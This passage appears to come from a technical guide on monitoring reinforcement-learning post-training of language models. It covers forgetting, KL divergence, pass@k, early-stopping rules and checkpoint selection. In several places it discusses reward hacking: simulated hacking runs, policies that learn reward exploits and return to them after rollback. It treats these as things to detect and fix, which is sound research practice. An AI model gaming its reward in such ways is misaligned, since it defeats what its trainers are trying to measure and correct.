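| Reward model | Athene-RM-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Algorithm | Online DPO | PPO |
| KL setting | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
| Updates | Up to 1,500 | 240 |
| Checkpoint | Highest length-normalised reward | Last |
| MATH500 | 47.4 → 35.0 | 71.6 → 79.2 |
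| AlpacaEval | 32.0 → 62.8 | 4.3 → 61.2 |

(PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, uses a second network to predict an answer's score, where GRPO uses the group average. The two studies used different judges for AlpacaEval.)

**Starting model.** Qwen3-4B-Base had no instruction tuning, so almost any training on answering questions might have helped it. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is instruction-tuned and from the same family as Meta's starting model. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2. The model answered each of the 500 problems only once, so that gain could be chance, but a true loss of 12 points is very unlikely. The training therefore doesn't always make an instruction-tuned Llama model worse at maths. However, this model's AlpacaEval score rose by only 14 points, so the training may have changed it less.

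Maths and statistics made up only 4.4% of the UltraFeedback prompts, so direct practice is unlikely to explain the gain. Repetition also seems unlikely to explain the low maths score in the Meta run that went through 1,000 prompts 47 times, because the run that went from maths to chat used 100,000 WildChat prompts and ended with an even lower score.

The **reward model** seems to be one of the more promising explanations. When Yin and colleagues used their reward model on maths prompts, without reference answers, the MATH500 score rose to 78.8. The reward model must therefore have scored correct maths higher often enough for the model being trained to learn from it. Chat training with two smaller reward models, trained on the same preference data, also preserved maths performance. Lanchantin and colleagues did not run this test with Athene. A team can check its own reward model before training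 by measuring how often it scores a right solution above a wrong one of similar length.

Leaving out the KL penalty doesn't necessarily reduce maths performance, since Yin and colleagues used no penalty and saw no loss. The Meta chat runs did use one, but with a β ten times smaller than in the online DPO maths runs. The mixed run had the same small β and kept its maths performance, presumably because maths was part of its reward. The number of updates could also matter, since the Meta run allowed six times as many at the same learning rate.

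Studies that train in sequence also disagree about whether the second stage harms skills from the first. Yin and colleagues trained on maths and then chat, and MATH500 rose from 79.8 to 83.2 in the chat stage. Training on chat and then maths lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2, while Arena-Hard barely changed. In the Meta study by Lanchantin and colleagues, maths training after chat raised AlpacaEval by 9 points. They suggest that chat benchmarks contain some maths and coding requests, which training with a verifier helps with, but this wouldn't explain the fall that Yin and colleagues found.

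We can't tell from these experiments which difference was responsible, because no run changes just one of them. They do show that chat training can either improve or harm maths performance, so a team has to measure the effect in its own run. Both studies found that mixing chat and maths prompts preserved maths performance. Yin and colleagues reached 81.0 on MATH500 when a verifier scored the maths half of the prompts, and 78.6 when the reward model scored all of them.

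### Losses that an average hides

*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models on one narrow domain at a time and tested them on ten other benchmarks. Average scores over the ten stayed roughly flat, but scores on single benchmarks fell by up to 67% of their starting value. In the worst case, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on questions about medical books reached 99.8% accuracy in that domain, but its reasoning on other tasks, though still fluent and well structured, no longer matched the images. Text-only models lost far less.

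To make such losses visible, Kumar and colleagues plot a worst-k curve:

worst-k change = average relative change on the k benchmarks that fell most

The curve plots the average change over the k worst benchmarks. At k = 1 this is the change on the worst benchmark, and at k = 10 it is the average across all ten. If one benchmark falls by 40% and the other nine rise by 4.4% each, the overall average is about zero but the curve starts at −40%.

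The left end of the curve will look bad even if nothing has changed, because the worst of ten noisy measurements is partly due to chance. If each difference has a standard error of 2 points, the worst of ten unchanged benchmarks will show a fall of about 3 points on average. A fresh evaluation of that benchmark is enough to check whether the fall is real. Relative changes also exaggerate small losses on hard benchmarks, where a fall from 10% to 8% counts as −20%.

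Comparing only with the starting model can also hide a loss. In one of the verifier runs by Yin and colleagues, the score on the science test GPQA rose from 43.4 to 53.5 by the fifth pass through the data, then fell to 38.9 by the fifteenth. That final score is less than 5 points below the start but almost 15 below the peak. The test had only 198 questions, so the peak was probably partly luck, but a team that compared only the start and end of the run would still have missed most of the decline.

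Shen and colleagues separate the gains from the losses by tracking each problem's solve rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are right:

attained gain = average of (best solve rate so far − solve rate at the start)

unrecovered loss = average of (best solve rate so far − solve rate now)

The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. For Qwen3-8B-Base on maths, standard training had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, for a net improvement of 10.7. Adding a small training term for earlier right answers reduced the attained gain to 22.1 but also reduced the unrecovered loss to 4.5, which raised the net improvement to 17.6.

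Picking the best of many noisy estimates inflates both quantities by the same amount. A team therefore needs to sample many answers per problem, and should compare the unrecovered loss with the apparent loss it measures when it evaluates one unchanged checkpoint repeatedly.

### Entropy, answer length and KL divergence

Training programs can log three warning signs from the answers they already generate. Logging them takes almost no extra compute, but none of them directly measures a skill the model already had.

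**Entropy** measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. The usual training curve averages this over every token in the sampled answers.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy fell substantially in all their online and semi-online maths runs, whichever algorithm they used, while average answer length stayed stable. The offline run showed no fall, but they measured its entropy on answers that the current policy had not written, so they could have missed a fall. Adding an entropy bonus to the training objective did not reliably keep entropy stable.

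Entropy fell less in the chat runs than in the maths runs. A team relying on entropy to detect lost skills would have worried about the maths runs, which improved at maths without getting worse at chat, and overlooked the chat training that damaged maths. Falling entropy is a reason to check whether answers to the trained prompts are becoming less varied, but it is weak evidence about performance on other tasks.

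Answer length collapsed in some of the Meta maths runs. Early in training, shorter answers were more likely to be right than longer ones, so the chosen answer in an online DPO pair tended to be the shorter one, and the updates pushed the model towards shorter answers. In stable runs, answers later grew gradually longer. Collapse was more likely when the researchers stopped updating the reference model to newer versions of the policy, or when they trained faster.

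It helps to log answer length separately for each kind of task, because an average over all prompts could hide a collapse in length on one task if answers on another grew longer. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, the median MATH500 answer stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the base model's 466, while the AlpacaEval medians ranged from 400 to 729 tokens depending on the prompts and reward.

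KL divergence is the best-supported predictor of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models on new tasks, some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. They had also changed less, as measured by KL divergence on the new task.

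The researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The researchers also constructed training labels that kept KL divergence as low as possible, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

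Shenfeld and colleagues measured forward KL divergence, which uses answers sampled from the starting model. Training programs usually log reverse KL, described in the first section, which uses answers sampled from the policy. Reverse KL did almost as well with the small network, at 93%. A team that wants forward KL can generate a few hundred answers from the starting model once, then compute the probability of those same answers under each checkpoint.

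*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) later found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks, so KL divergence accounted for only 27% of the variation in forgetting. The results also rule out a single KL threshold that could serve as an alarm for every training run. One model trained with GRPO on number puzzles had a KL divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while another, fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

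Most of this correlation seems to come from the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The six GRPO results that Chen and colleagues list range from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 1.6, and the model with the largest loss has a KL divergence of only 2.6. The correlation is therefore weak support for using KL divergence to rank the checkpoints of a single online run.

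*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though it had only six results for each combination of model and task. Some papers, such as *GFT* (2026), nevertheless use KL divergence as a proxy for forgetting.

One problem is where the divergence is measured. As Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, point out, the usual penalty covers only the current task, so it can't guarantee that other knowledge survives. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from KL divergence measured on the old task instead. For a score between 0 and 1, the argument gives:

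fall in old-task score ≤ √(KL divergence on old-task answers ÷ 2)

A KL divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to 10 percentage points, but at 2 or more the formula permits a total loss. The divergence is summed over all the tokens in an answer, so it easily exceeds 2 for long answers. The limit is rarely useful as a guarantee, but it is a reason to measure KL divergence on prompts for the old skills as well as on the training prompts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures it on the tasks that the model is supposed to retain.

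Experiments with KL penalties support the same caution. In the vision-language runs, GRPO with a KL penalty still lost up to 36% on a single benchmark with Qwen models, and 53% with a Gemma model. Kumar and colleagues reduced these losses much further by penalising changes in the policy's predictions on sequences of random tokens. Their worst loss stayed below 10% in all nine combinations of Qwen model size and domain, and below 4% with the Gemma model. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not consistently prevent collapse at high learning rates.

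Reinforcement learning may have seemed to cause little forgetting in earlier work because the new tasks were familiar. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Meta used, on instruction following, general knowledge and number puzzles. Its AlpacaEval score stayed within 1.5 points of the original 41.6. In a simulation, however, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the target moved further from what the model already did.

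### Telling a format failure from lost ability

A policy can score poorly on a task it can still do. In the maths run by Yin and colleagues, the score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass through the training prompts, then reached 81.1 after five passes. The researchers attribute such early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. The policy is very unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from maths problems. Stopping the run after the first pass would have missed the later improvement.

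The easiest check is to reparse the saved answers with a more tolerant program. Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made its Python code invalid. Converting these characters to real line breaks raised its score on the coding test MBPP from 9.8 to 43.1. Without this correction, the best training run would have appeared to gain 57 points instead of 24. The more tolerant program has to score every checkpoint, including the starting model.

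Sorting wrong answers by cause gives more detail. Yin and colleagues had a judge model label each wrong MATH500 answer as a format error or a reasoning error. The judge called almost every answer without an extractable result a format error, even when the text was repetitive nonsense, so the researchers added stricter rules. They counted degenerate text as a reasoning error, and accepted a format error only if the correct result appeared near the end of the answer or the answer matched it once units were removed. They then read the main models' remaining format errors by hand and reclassified three unfinished answers as reasoning errors.

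| Model | Right | Format errors | Reasoning errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.6% | 1.8% | 26.6% |
| After chat training | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| After maths training | 79.8% | 0.6% | 19.6% |

Chat training improved the score by 7.6 points, of which only one point came from better formatting. When a score falls, the same method separates formatting errors from wrong answers.

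If the working is sound but the final line is missing, the team can re-prompt the checkpoint with clearer format instructions or one worked example. The starting model needs the same new prompt, since it may improve too. If the gap between their scores closes, the checkpoint still has the skill but no longer uses it under the original prompt. This change can matter to users, who won't know the better prompt.

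More samples per problem show whether the policy can still find the right answer at all. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a policy solves a problem with probability m, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − m)^k

In practice, the team generates n answers, counts the c right ones, and works out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

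pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 right answers out of 32, pass@8 is 44%.

Pass@k with a high k distinguishes a skill the model uses less often from one it has almost lost, which ordinary accuracy (pass@1) can miss. If a problem's solve rate falls from 50% to 10%, pass@1 drops by 40 points but pass@64 stays above 99%. The policy still produces right answers, so further training can reinforce them. If the rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, pass@1 drops by only about 5 points, but pass@64 drops from 96% to 6%. Further online training would then rarely produce a right answer to reinforce.

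Shen and colleagues found that, on maths and coding problems, standard training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k below the starting model's. One coding model had a pass@64 of 70.3% after standard training, compared with 83.7% when training also replayed earlier correct answers. On logic puzzles, both pass@1 and pass@k at large k rose.

Training doesn't always cause narrowing in maths either. Yin and colleagues found that chat training and maths training each raised pass@k on 90 AIME problems at every k up to 32. On the 30 problems from 2026 alone, the base model beat both trained models at k = 32, but only by two or three problems.

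A format failure that affects every answer lowers pass@k just as a real loss of skill would, so reparsing must come before interpreting the score. Guessing inflates pass@k on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random answers give a pass@8 of 90%.

Lanchantin and colleagues report neither a format check nor pass@k for the fall in MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, so it is unclear how much maths ability the model actually lost. If they saved the 50 answers they generated for each problem, those would be enough to do both.

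## Deciding when to stop, roll back or keep training

A *patience rule* stops a run after k falls in a row in a held-out score and keeps the best earlier checkpoint. If k is 2 and the scores are 52, 55, 57, 56 and 54, the run stops at the fifth evaluation and the team keeps the third checkpoint. The team should fix k before training, because a fall is easy to explain away when the run has already cost a lot.

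### A patience rule in simulation

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a patience rule to the software that allocates processors on a platform where many customers train models. After each evaluation, the software compares the new score with the previous one. If the score fell, it adds one to a counter. Otherwise, it resets the counter to zero. When the counter reaches k, the software stops the run, saves its best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

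The researchers tested this on training curves that a program generated from formulas, and trained no models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the "hacking" runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, the healthy runs, the score rose until the end with some noise. The software received the scores but not the type of run.

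The table gives results for 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were hacking, recall is the share of hacking runs that the rule stopped, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-hacking runs that it stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvalStop, k = 2 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 50% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
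| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

The training loss did badly because the simulated loss levels off at about the same point in both types of run.

A false-alarm rate of 64.5% is oddly low for a rule that stops every RLHF run at a fixed point. The figure makes sense if the denominator includes the platform's other fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the rate would then be 100% for this rule and about 2.3% for EvalStop.

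When the software stopped a job after one fall in the score (k = 1), it stopped 127 jobs, although only about 96 were hacking. With k at 3 it stopped 57, and with k at 4 it stopped only 2, because the simulated scores peak too late for four falls to follow.

The late peak also makes the results sensitive to how often the software evaluates a run. Evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while evaluating after every 15% (the default) saved 9.9% and after every 30% saved 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent evaluation can save more compute than it uses. However, they report no false-alarm rates for these intervals, and more evaluations make noise more likely to trigger the rule.

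Noisier scores increased the rule's false alarms and lowered its recall. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the false alarm rate was 7.2% and recall was 88.9%. At 0.12, the figures were 14.0% and 69.6%. For comparison, scores in hacking runs fall by 0.1 to 0.3 after their peak.

The counter can also miss a noisy decline, a weakness that smooth simulated curves are unlikely to reveal. Scores of 60, 57, 58, 55, 56 and 53 show a clear decline, but each small rise resets the counter, so the rule never fires. Counting evaluations since the best score would catch this decline, but it would also stop more runs that are merely flat.

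### False alarms in a flat run

Suppose the policy has stopped improving but isn't getting worse, so each score is the same true value plus independent noise. Three successive readings can come in six orders, all equally likely, and one of those orders is a double fall. A rule with k = 2 therefore has a one-in-six chance of firing on any particular three readings. A longer run contains more sets of three, and counting all the possible orders gives the chance that the rule fires at least once:

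| Evaluations in the run | k = 2 | k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 21 | 97% | 49% |

An EvalStop run has roughly six evaluations at the default interval, and the 1,000-step schedule described earlier has 21. With that schedule, k = 2 would stop almost every flat run.

This problem rarely shows up in the simulation because its healthy runs keep rising. For example, if the true score gains 3 points between evaluations and each reading has a standard error of 2 points, three consecutive readings fall in order only about 0.3% of the time, because noise has to overcome the gain twice in a row. When the true score is flat, this happens 17% of the time. Real runs often level off, but the simulation contains no RLHF runs that do.

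A team may lose little by stopping a flat run, since it keeps a checkpoint about as good as any later one and saves the remaining compute. It loses much only if the run would have improved later, as R1-Zero did when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length. The team shouldn't treat the alarm as evidence of reward hacking, or it may spend days looking for an exploit that doesn't exist.

### Requiring a minimum drop

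Ignoring small drops is a simple way to reduce false alarms. The smallest drop that counts should depend on the benchmark, because some scores are much noisier than others. *Olmo 3* evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations. Multiplying that average by √2 gives the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints on the same tasks, and the last column shows twice that error.

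| Benchmark | Standard deviation between repeats | Two standard errors of a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

A one-point fall is therefore worth investigating on MATH but not on GPQA. Requiring two successive falls to total at least two standard errors cuts the chance of a false alarm on any three readings of a flat run from 17% to just under 2%. Over ten evaluations, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 15%, instead of 77%.

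The paired test described in the section on held-out tasks makes fuller use of the saved answers when comparing the latest checkpoint with the best one. The best checkpoint's score is probably partly due to luck, so generating fresh answers from both checkpoints before testing makes the comparison fairer.

These thresholds are rules of thumb. No published work tests either k = 2 or the two-standard-error minimum on real training curves, and Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of EvalStop on public training logs. A team with logs from earlier runs can test the rules itself by checking when each would have triggered and what the team would have lost by stopping then.

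### Runs that declined or levelled off

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to repair faulty machine-learning code. Held-out performance eventually fell under all three training schedules they tried. The easy-task run declined during a 50-step extension past step 150, and the hard-task run dropped sharply after step 400. The third run, which moved from easy to medium to hard tasks, declined after step 72 of its hard stage, or step 316 overall.

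For each of the three runs, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest held-out score at that run's target difficulty. No single stopping point would have suited all three, because stopping at step 150 would have ended the hard-task run 250 steps too early, and stopping at step 400 would have taken the other two well past their peaks.

Wu and colleagues describe the declines as overfitting. This is plausible, because the training pool had only 40 repositories and each step used 10 tasks, so the hard-task run had used each repository about 100 times by step 400. The sharp drop in that run could also be a training collapse, which would need a different fix.

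Stopping at the right point also doesn't protect skills that the held-out score doesn't measure. The best checkpoint of the easy-task run resolved 17.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a test of general software repair, compared with 24.3% for the model before any of this training. Some of that loss may come from the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

Not every run gets worse after it stops improving. Verma used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and evaluated it on the 1,319 test problems:

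| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 81.7% | 93.0% | 94.62% | 94.62% | 94.54% | 94.85% |

The last checkpoint scored highest, but it solved only three more problems than the checkpoint from step 100. Verma concludes that the run should have stopped earlier, since 60% of its steps came after step 100.

A patience rule that counts drops in the score would not have stopped this run, because the score dropped only once. A second rule is needed to detect a plateau, such as stopping after two evaluations that fail to beat the best score by at least one point. That rule would have stopped the run at step 200 and kept the checkpoint from step 100. The one-point margin is another untested rule of thumb, and it would be too strict for a run that improves slowly but steadily.

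**A plateau with no training signal.** A flat curve can also mean that the reward no longer distinguishes between answers. Verma recommends logging the share of questions that give GRPO no signal because all their answers score the same. Verma advises changing the reward if most questions give no signal, and stopping training if answers still vary and the average is close to a sensible ceiling.

The share of questions without a signal is ambiguous on its own. A policy that solves every question 95% of the time gets all eight answers right on 66% of them, so a successful run will also have many questions without a signal. Logging all-right and all-wrong questions separately resolves the ambiguity. If most are all-right, the policy has mastered the training set and needs harder prompts or no more training. If most are all-wrong, the questions are too hard or the reward needs to give partial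 credit.

In one of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition problems, with eight answers per problem. About 70% of the steps had a reward of exactly zero, and the team had drafted the decision to stop the run. The team changed its mind after seeing that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48, so some of the problems were still giving the model a useful signal.

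### A run that was worth extending

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model came out after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The same run then continued to step 2,300, and the result was released as Olmo 3.1. According to the *Olmo 3* announcement, the extension took 21 days on 224 GPUs. That comes to about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that the technical report uses for its cost estimates.

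| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The AIME 2025 score rose three times as much in the extension as in the first 750 steps. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, and they note that performance "had not yet fully saturated".

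AlpacaEval fell in both periods, by 4.4 and 5.1 points. Both falls exceed the 3.5-point threshold from the noise table, so they are probably real. At these three points, a patience rule with k = 2 would have stopped the run if it used only AlpacaEval, but not if it used AIME, ZebraLogic or IFBench. AlpacaEval declined even though about a fifth of the training prompts were general chat, with a judge model's scores included in the reward.

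A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt (AIML-TUDA) ran a similar extension on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with the same data and settings. *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports that 1,850 more steps raised instruction following by 6.6 points and safety by 3.8, but lowered chat by 10.5. Maths fell by half a point, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model had made a large gain. One model's improvement from longer training is therefore weak evidence that another will improve, even with the same recipe.

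Before extending a run, a team can check whether its most important held-out scores are still rising by more than their noise. It can then train for a limited number of further steps and decide again, keeping the earlier checkpoint as a fallback.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm should pause the run, because a paused run can resume if the alarm turns out to be false. To allow this, the team has to save the optimiser's state along with the model at each checkpoint. The state contains running averages of past updates, which affect the size and direction of the next ones.

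If the latest checkpoint scores below the best earlier one, the team evaluates both again by generating fresh answers to the same problems with the same settings. If the gap disappears, the run can continue. If it remains, the team can run the starting model through the same evaluation to check whether the measurement itself has broken.

The team should also check whether anyone changed the training settings shortly before the fall. During the hard stage of their third run, Wu and colleagues cut the model's turn limit per task from 80 to 60 to save memory. Over the next ten steps, the share of attempts that hit the limit rose from 42% to 81%, and the reward dipped. The model then adapted, and the held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the checkpoint they chose. Stopping during the dip would have lost that gain, so it makes sense to reset the patience counter after any deliberate change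 to the settings.

If the fall is real, reading answers to the same prompts from before and after the drop helps identify the cause. The previous two sections describe the patterns that indicate reward hacking and the collapses in entropy and answer length that can accompany a loss of skills.

**Roll back.** The best checkpoint is usually safe to restart from after ordinary overfitting. After reward hacking, the team may need to go back further, because a policy can learn an exploit before the held-out score peaks. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy can then quickly return to the exploit later. The team should search the answers from earlier checkpoints for the exploit and restart from a checkpoint whose answers don't show it.

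**The cause of a failure should be fixed before training resumes**, because restarting with the same reward, data and settings will often repeat it. An exploit needs a better reward or verifier, a lost skill needs prompts that train it, and overfitting needs new prompts. If training has become unstable, a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty may help. Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell what worked.

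Changing the reward can cause new problems, so the team should check the independent scores more often for a while afterward. Verma recommends partial credit when a right-or-wrong reward gives too little signal, but when one search agent was trained with partial credit, its reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A stronger KL penalty is a weak remedy for reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping earlier, and *Olmo 3* removed the penalty entirely and reported that this did not cause overoptimisation or instability. But resetting the penalty can help a run that has stalled. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose held-out score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply when the developers extended it with the same settings. In other cases, progress stalled while KL divergence jumped. To restore stability, the developers replaced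 the reference model in the KL penalty and reset the optimiser's state. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

Walsh and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with verifiable rewards on a mixture of tasks, then found that it scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model. To fix this, they added two stages of reinforcement learning, first on GSM8K's training problems and then on MATH's.

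These stages train on the same types of problem as the benchmarks, so a team that does this needs a different maths test to measure the improvement. It should also rerun all the held-out tasks afterwards.

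## Rules for choosing one checkpoint from verifiable and preference scores

The verifiable score and the preference score often peak at different points in a run, so choosing one checkpoint means giving up some of one score for more of the other. Every selection rule, even a seemingly neutral plain average, determines how much of one to trade for the other. Most papers on training with verifiable rewards don't specify their rule, according to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026).

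In an invented run for comparing the rules, a verifier marks held-out maths problems and a reward model scores answers to held-out chat prompts. The starting model's average reward score is set to zero.

| Step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths accuracy | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Reward-model score | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

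### Best on one score

The simplest rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest value of one score. That is step 400 for maths accuracy and step 1000 for the reward model score, but at step 1000 maths accuracy is lower than before training. Using this rule means assuming that the other score either doesn't matter or rises and falls with the first.

*PragReST* chooses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 100 examples per section of the selection set, using a fixed random seed. An answer counts as correct only if its margin is above 0.8. This rule is reasonable for a project with a single goal, and the paper gives enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

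Choosing a checkpoint by one score can sacrifice a lot on the other for a small gain. In one run by Yin and colleagues, a reward model scored both maths and chat prompts. Between the tenth and fifteenth pass through the data, MATH500 fell from 79.8 to 78.6 while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 42.5 to 54.0. Choosing by MATH500 alone would give up 11.5 points of win rate to solve six more maths problems. A repeat with another random seed differed by ten problems, so the six-problem difference may be due to chance.

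### Averages and the exchange rate inside them

The raw average is

(maths accuracy + reward-model score) ÷ 2

The combined score rises from 0.24 at step 0 to 2.52 at step 1000, so this rule selects step 1000. Over the whole run, maths accuracy varies by only 0.14 and the reward-model score by 4.6, so accuracy hardly affects the result.

It helps to write any weighted average in the form

value = accuracy in percentage points + w × reward-model score

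where w is an exchange rate, the number of accuracy points that the team would give up for one reward-model point. Moving from step 600 to step 800 costs 5 accuracy points and gains 0.9 reward-model points, which is only worth it if w is above 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6. The same calculation for the other steps gives the choice at every exchange rate:

| Exchange rate w | Chosen step |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1.1 | 400 |
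| 1.1 to 5.6 | 600 |
| 5.6 to 10 | 800 |
| Above 10 | 1000 |

The raw average sets w at 100, because it counts one reward-model point as much as an accuracy of 1.00. Few teams would choose that value on purpose. A team doesn't need to know w precisely, since any value from 1.1 to 5.6 leads to the same checkpoint in the table.

An equal-weight average can mostly reflect one score even when both are in percent. In the run by Yin and colleagues, AlpacaEval rose by 50 points from the base model to the last checkpoint and MATH500 rose by 7, so changes in the average would come mostly from AlpacaEval.

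Skills with more benchmarks also count for more in an average score. *Olmo 3* ranked the reinforcement learning checkpoints of its Instruct models by average score. Its results table for the 32-billion-parameter model has 20 benchmarks, including four for maths and one for chat, AlpacaEval. If all 20 count equally, the average rose by 4.8 points during reinforcement learning. The two AIME maths contests accounted for 3.4 of those points, while a ten-point fall on AlpacaEval lowered the average by only 0.5.

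**Min-max rescaling** is a common remedy for mismatched units. It maps each score to a range from 0 to 1 before averaging:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score in the run) ÷ (highest − lowest)

At step 600, the rescaled scores are 0.93 for maths and 0.63 for the reward model, which average 0.78. Steps 400 and 800 average 0.72 and 0.70, so the rule picks step 600. The rule assumes that the full ranges of the two scores in this run matter equally, so 14 accuracy points count as much as 4.6 reward-model points, and w is about 3.

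Averaging ranks avoids combining scores in different units, but it ignores the size of the differences. In the example, steps 400 and 600 tie for first place. Adding a checkpoint with an accuracy of 0.56 and a reward-model score of 2.5 breaks the tie in favour of step 600, although the new checkpoint is worse than step 600 on both scores.

Weighted averages can also miss good compromises. Suppose the maths accuracy at step 600 were 0.54 instead of 0.57. Step 600 would still have higher maths accuracy than step 800 and a higher reward-model score than step 400, but no value of w would select it. Step 400 would have a higher weighted average than step 600 when w is below 4.4, and step 800 would when w is above 2.2, so at least one of them would always rank above it. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to training on a weighted sum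 of rewards.

### Floors

A floor rule removes every checkpoint below a minimum on one score, then picks the remaining checkpoint with the highest value on the other. It picks step 800 if the floor is 0.47, the starting model's accuracy, and step 600 if the floor is 0.57, one point below the best accuracy in the run.

Using a floor assumes that extra accuracy above it has no value and that nothing can make up for accuracy below it. That suits a hard requirement, such as a maximum rate of unsafe answers, but it can waste gains on a skill the team wants to improve. With the floor at 0.47, the rule gives up 6 of the 11 accuracy points the run had gained by step 400.

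A floor can also make the choice depend on a single problem. If the maths set has 500 problems, step 600 solves 285 of them and exactly meets the 0.57 floor. One more wrong answer would put it below the floor, and the choice would move to step 400.

Safe RLHF, a method that Li and colleagues use as a baseline, builds a floor into training by maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods on a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF:

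| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| GAPO, their new method | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |

Safe RLHF more than doubled helpfulness but left harmlessness almost unchanged, as expected from a rule that doesn't reward harmlessness above the floor. The raw average also fails badly in this table, since training only for harmlessness raised it above the starting model's even though helpfulness fell by 9.5 points.

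### Worst-case improvement

Another rule looks at each checkpoint's smallest gain and picks the checkpoint where that gain is largest:

worst-case improvement = the smaller of (accuracy gain ÷ accuracy scale) and (reward-model gain ÷ reward-model scale)

The scales are necessary here too, because the accuracy gain is always the smaller number in raw units and the rule would pick the best maths checkpoint. If the team treats one reward-model point as worth 3 accuracy points, the gains at step 600 are 10 accuracy points in maths and the equivalent of 8.7 in preference. The worst-case improvement is 8.7 at step 600, compared with 6 at step 400 and 5 at step 800, so the rule picks step 600.

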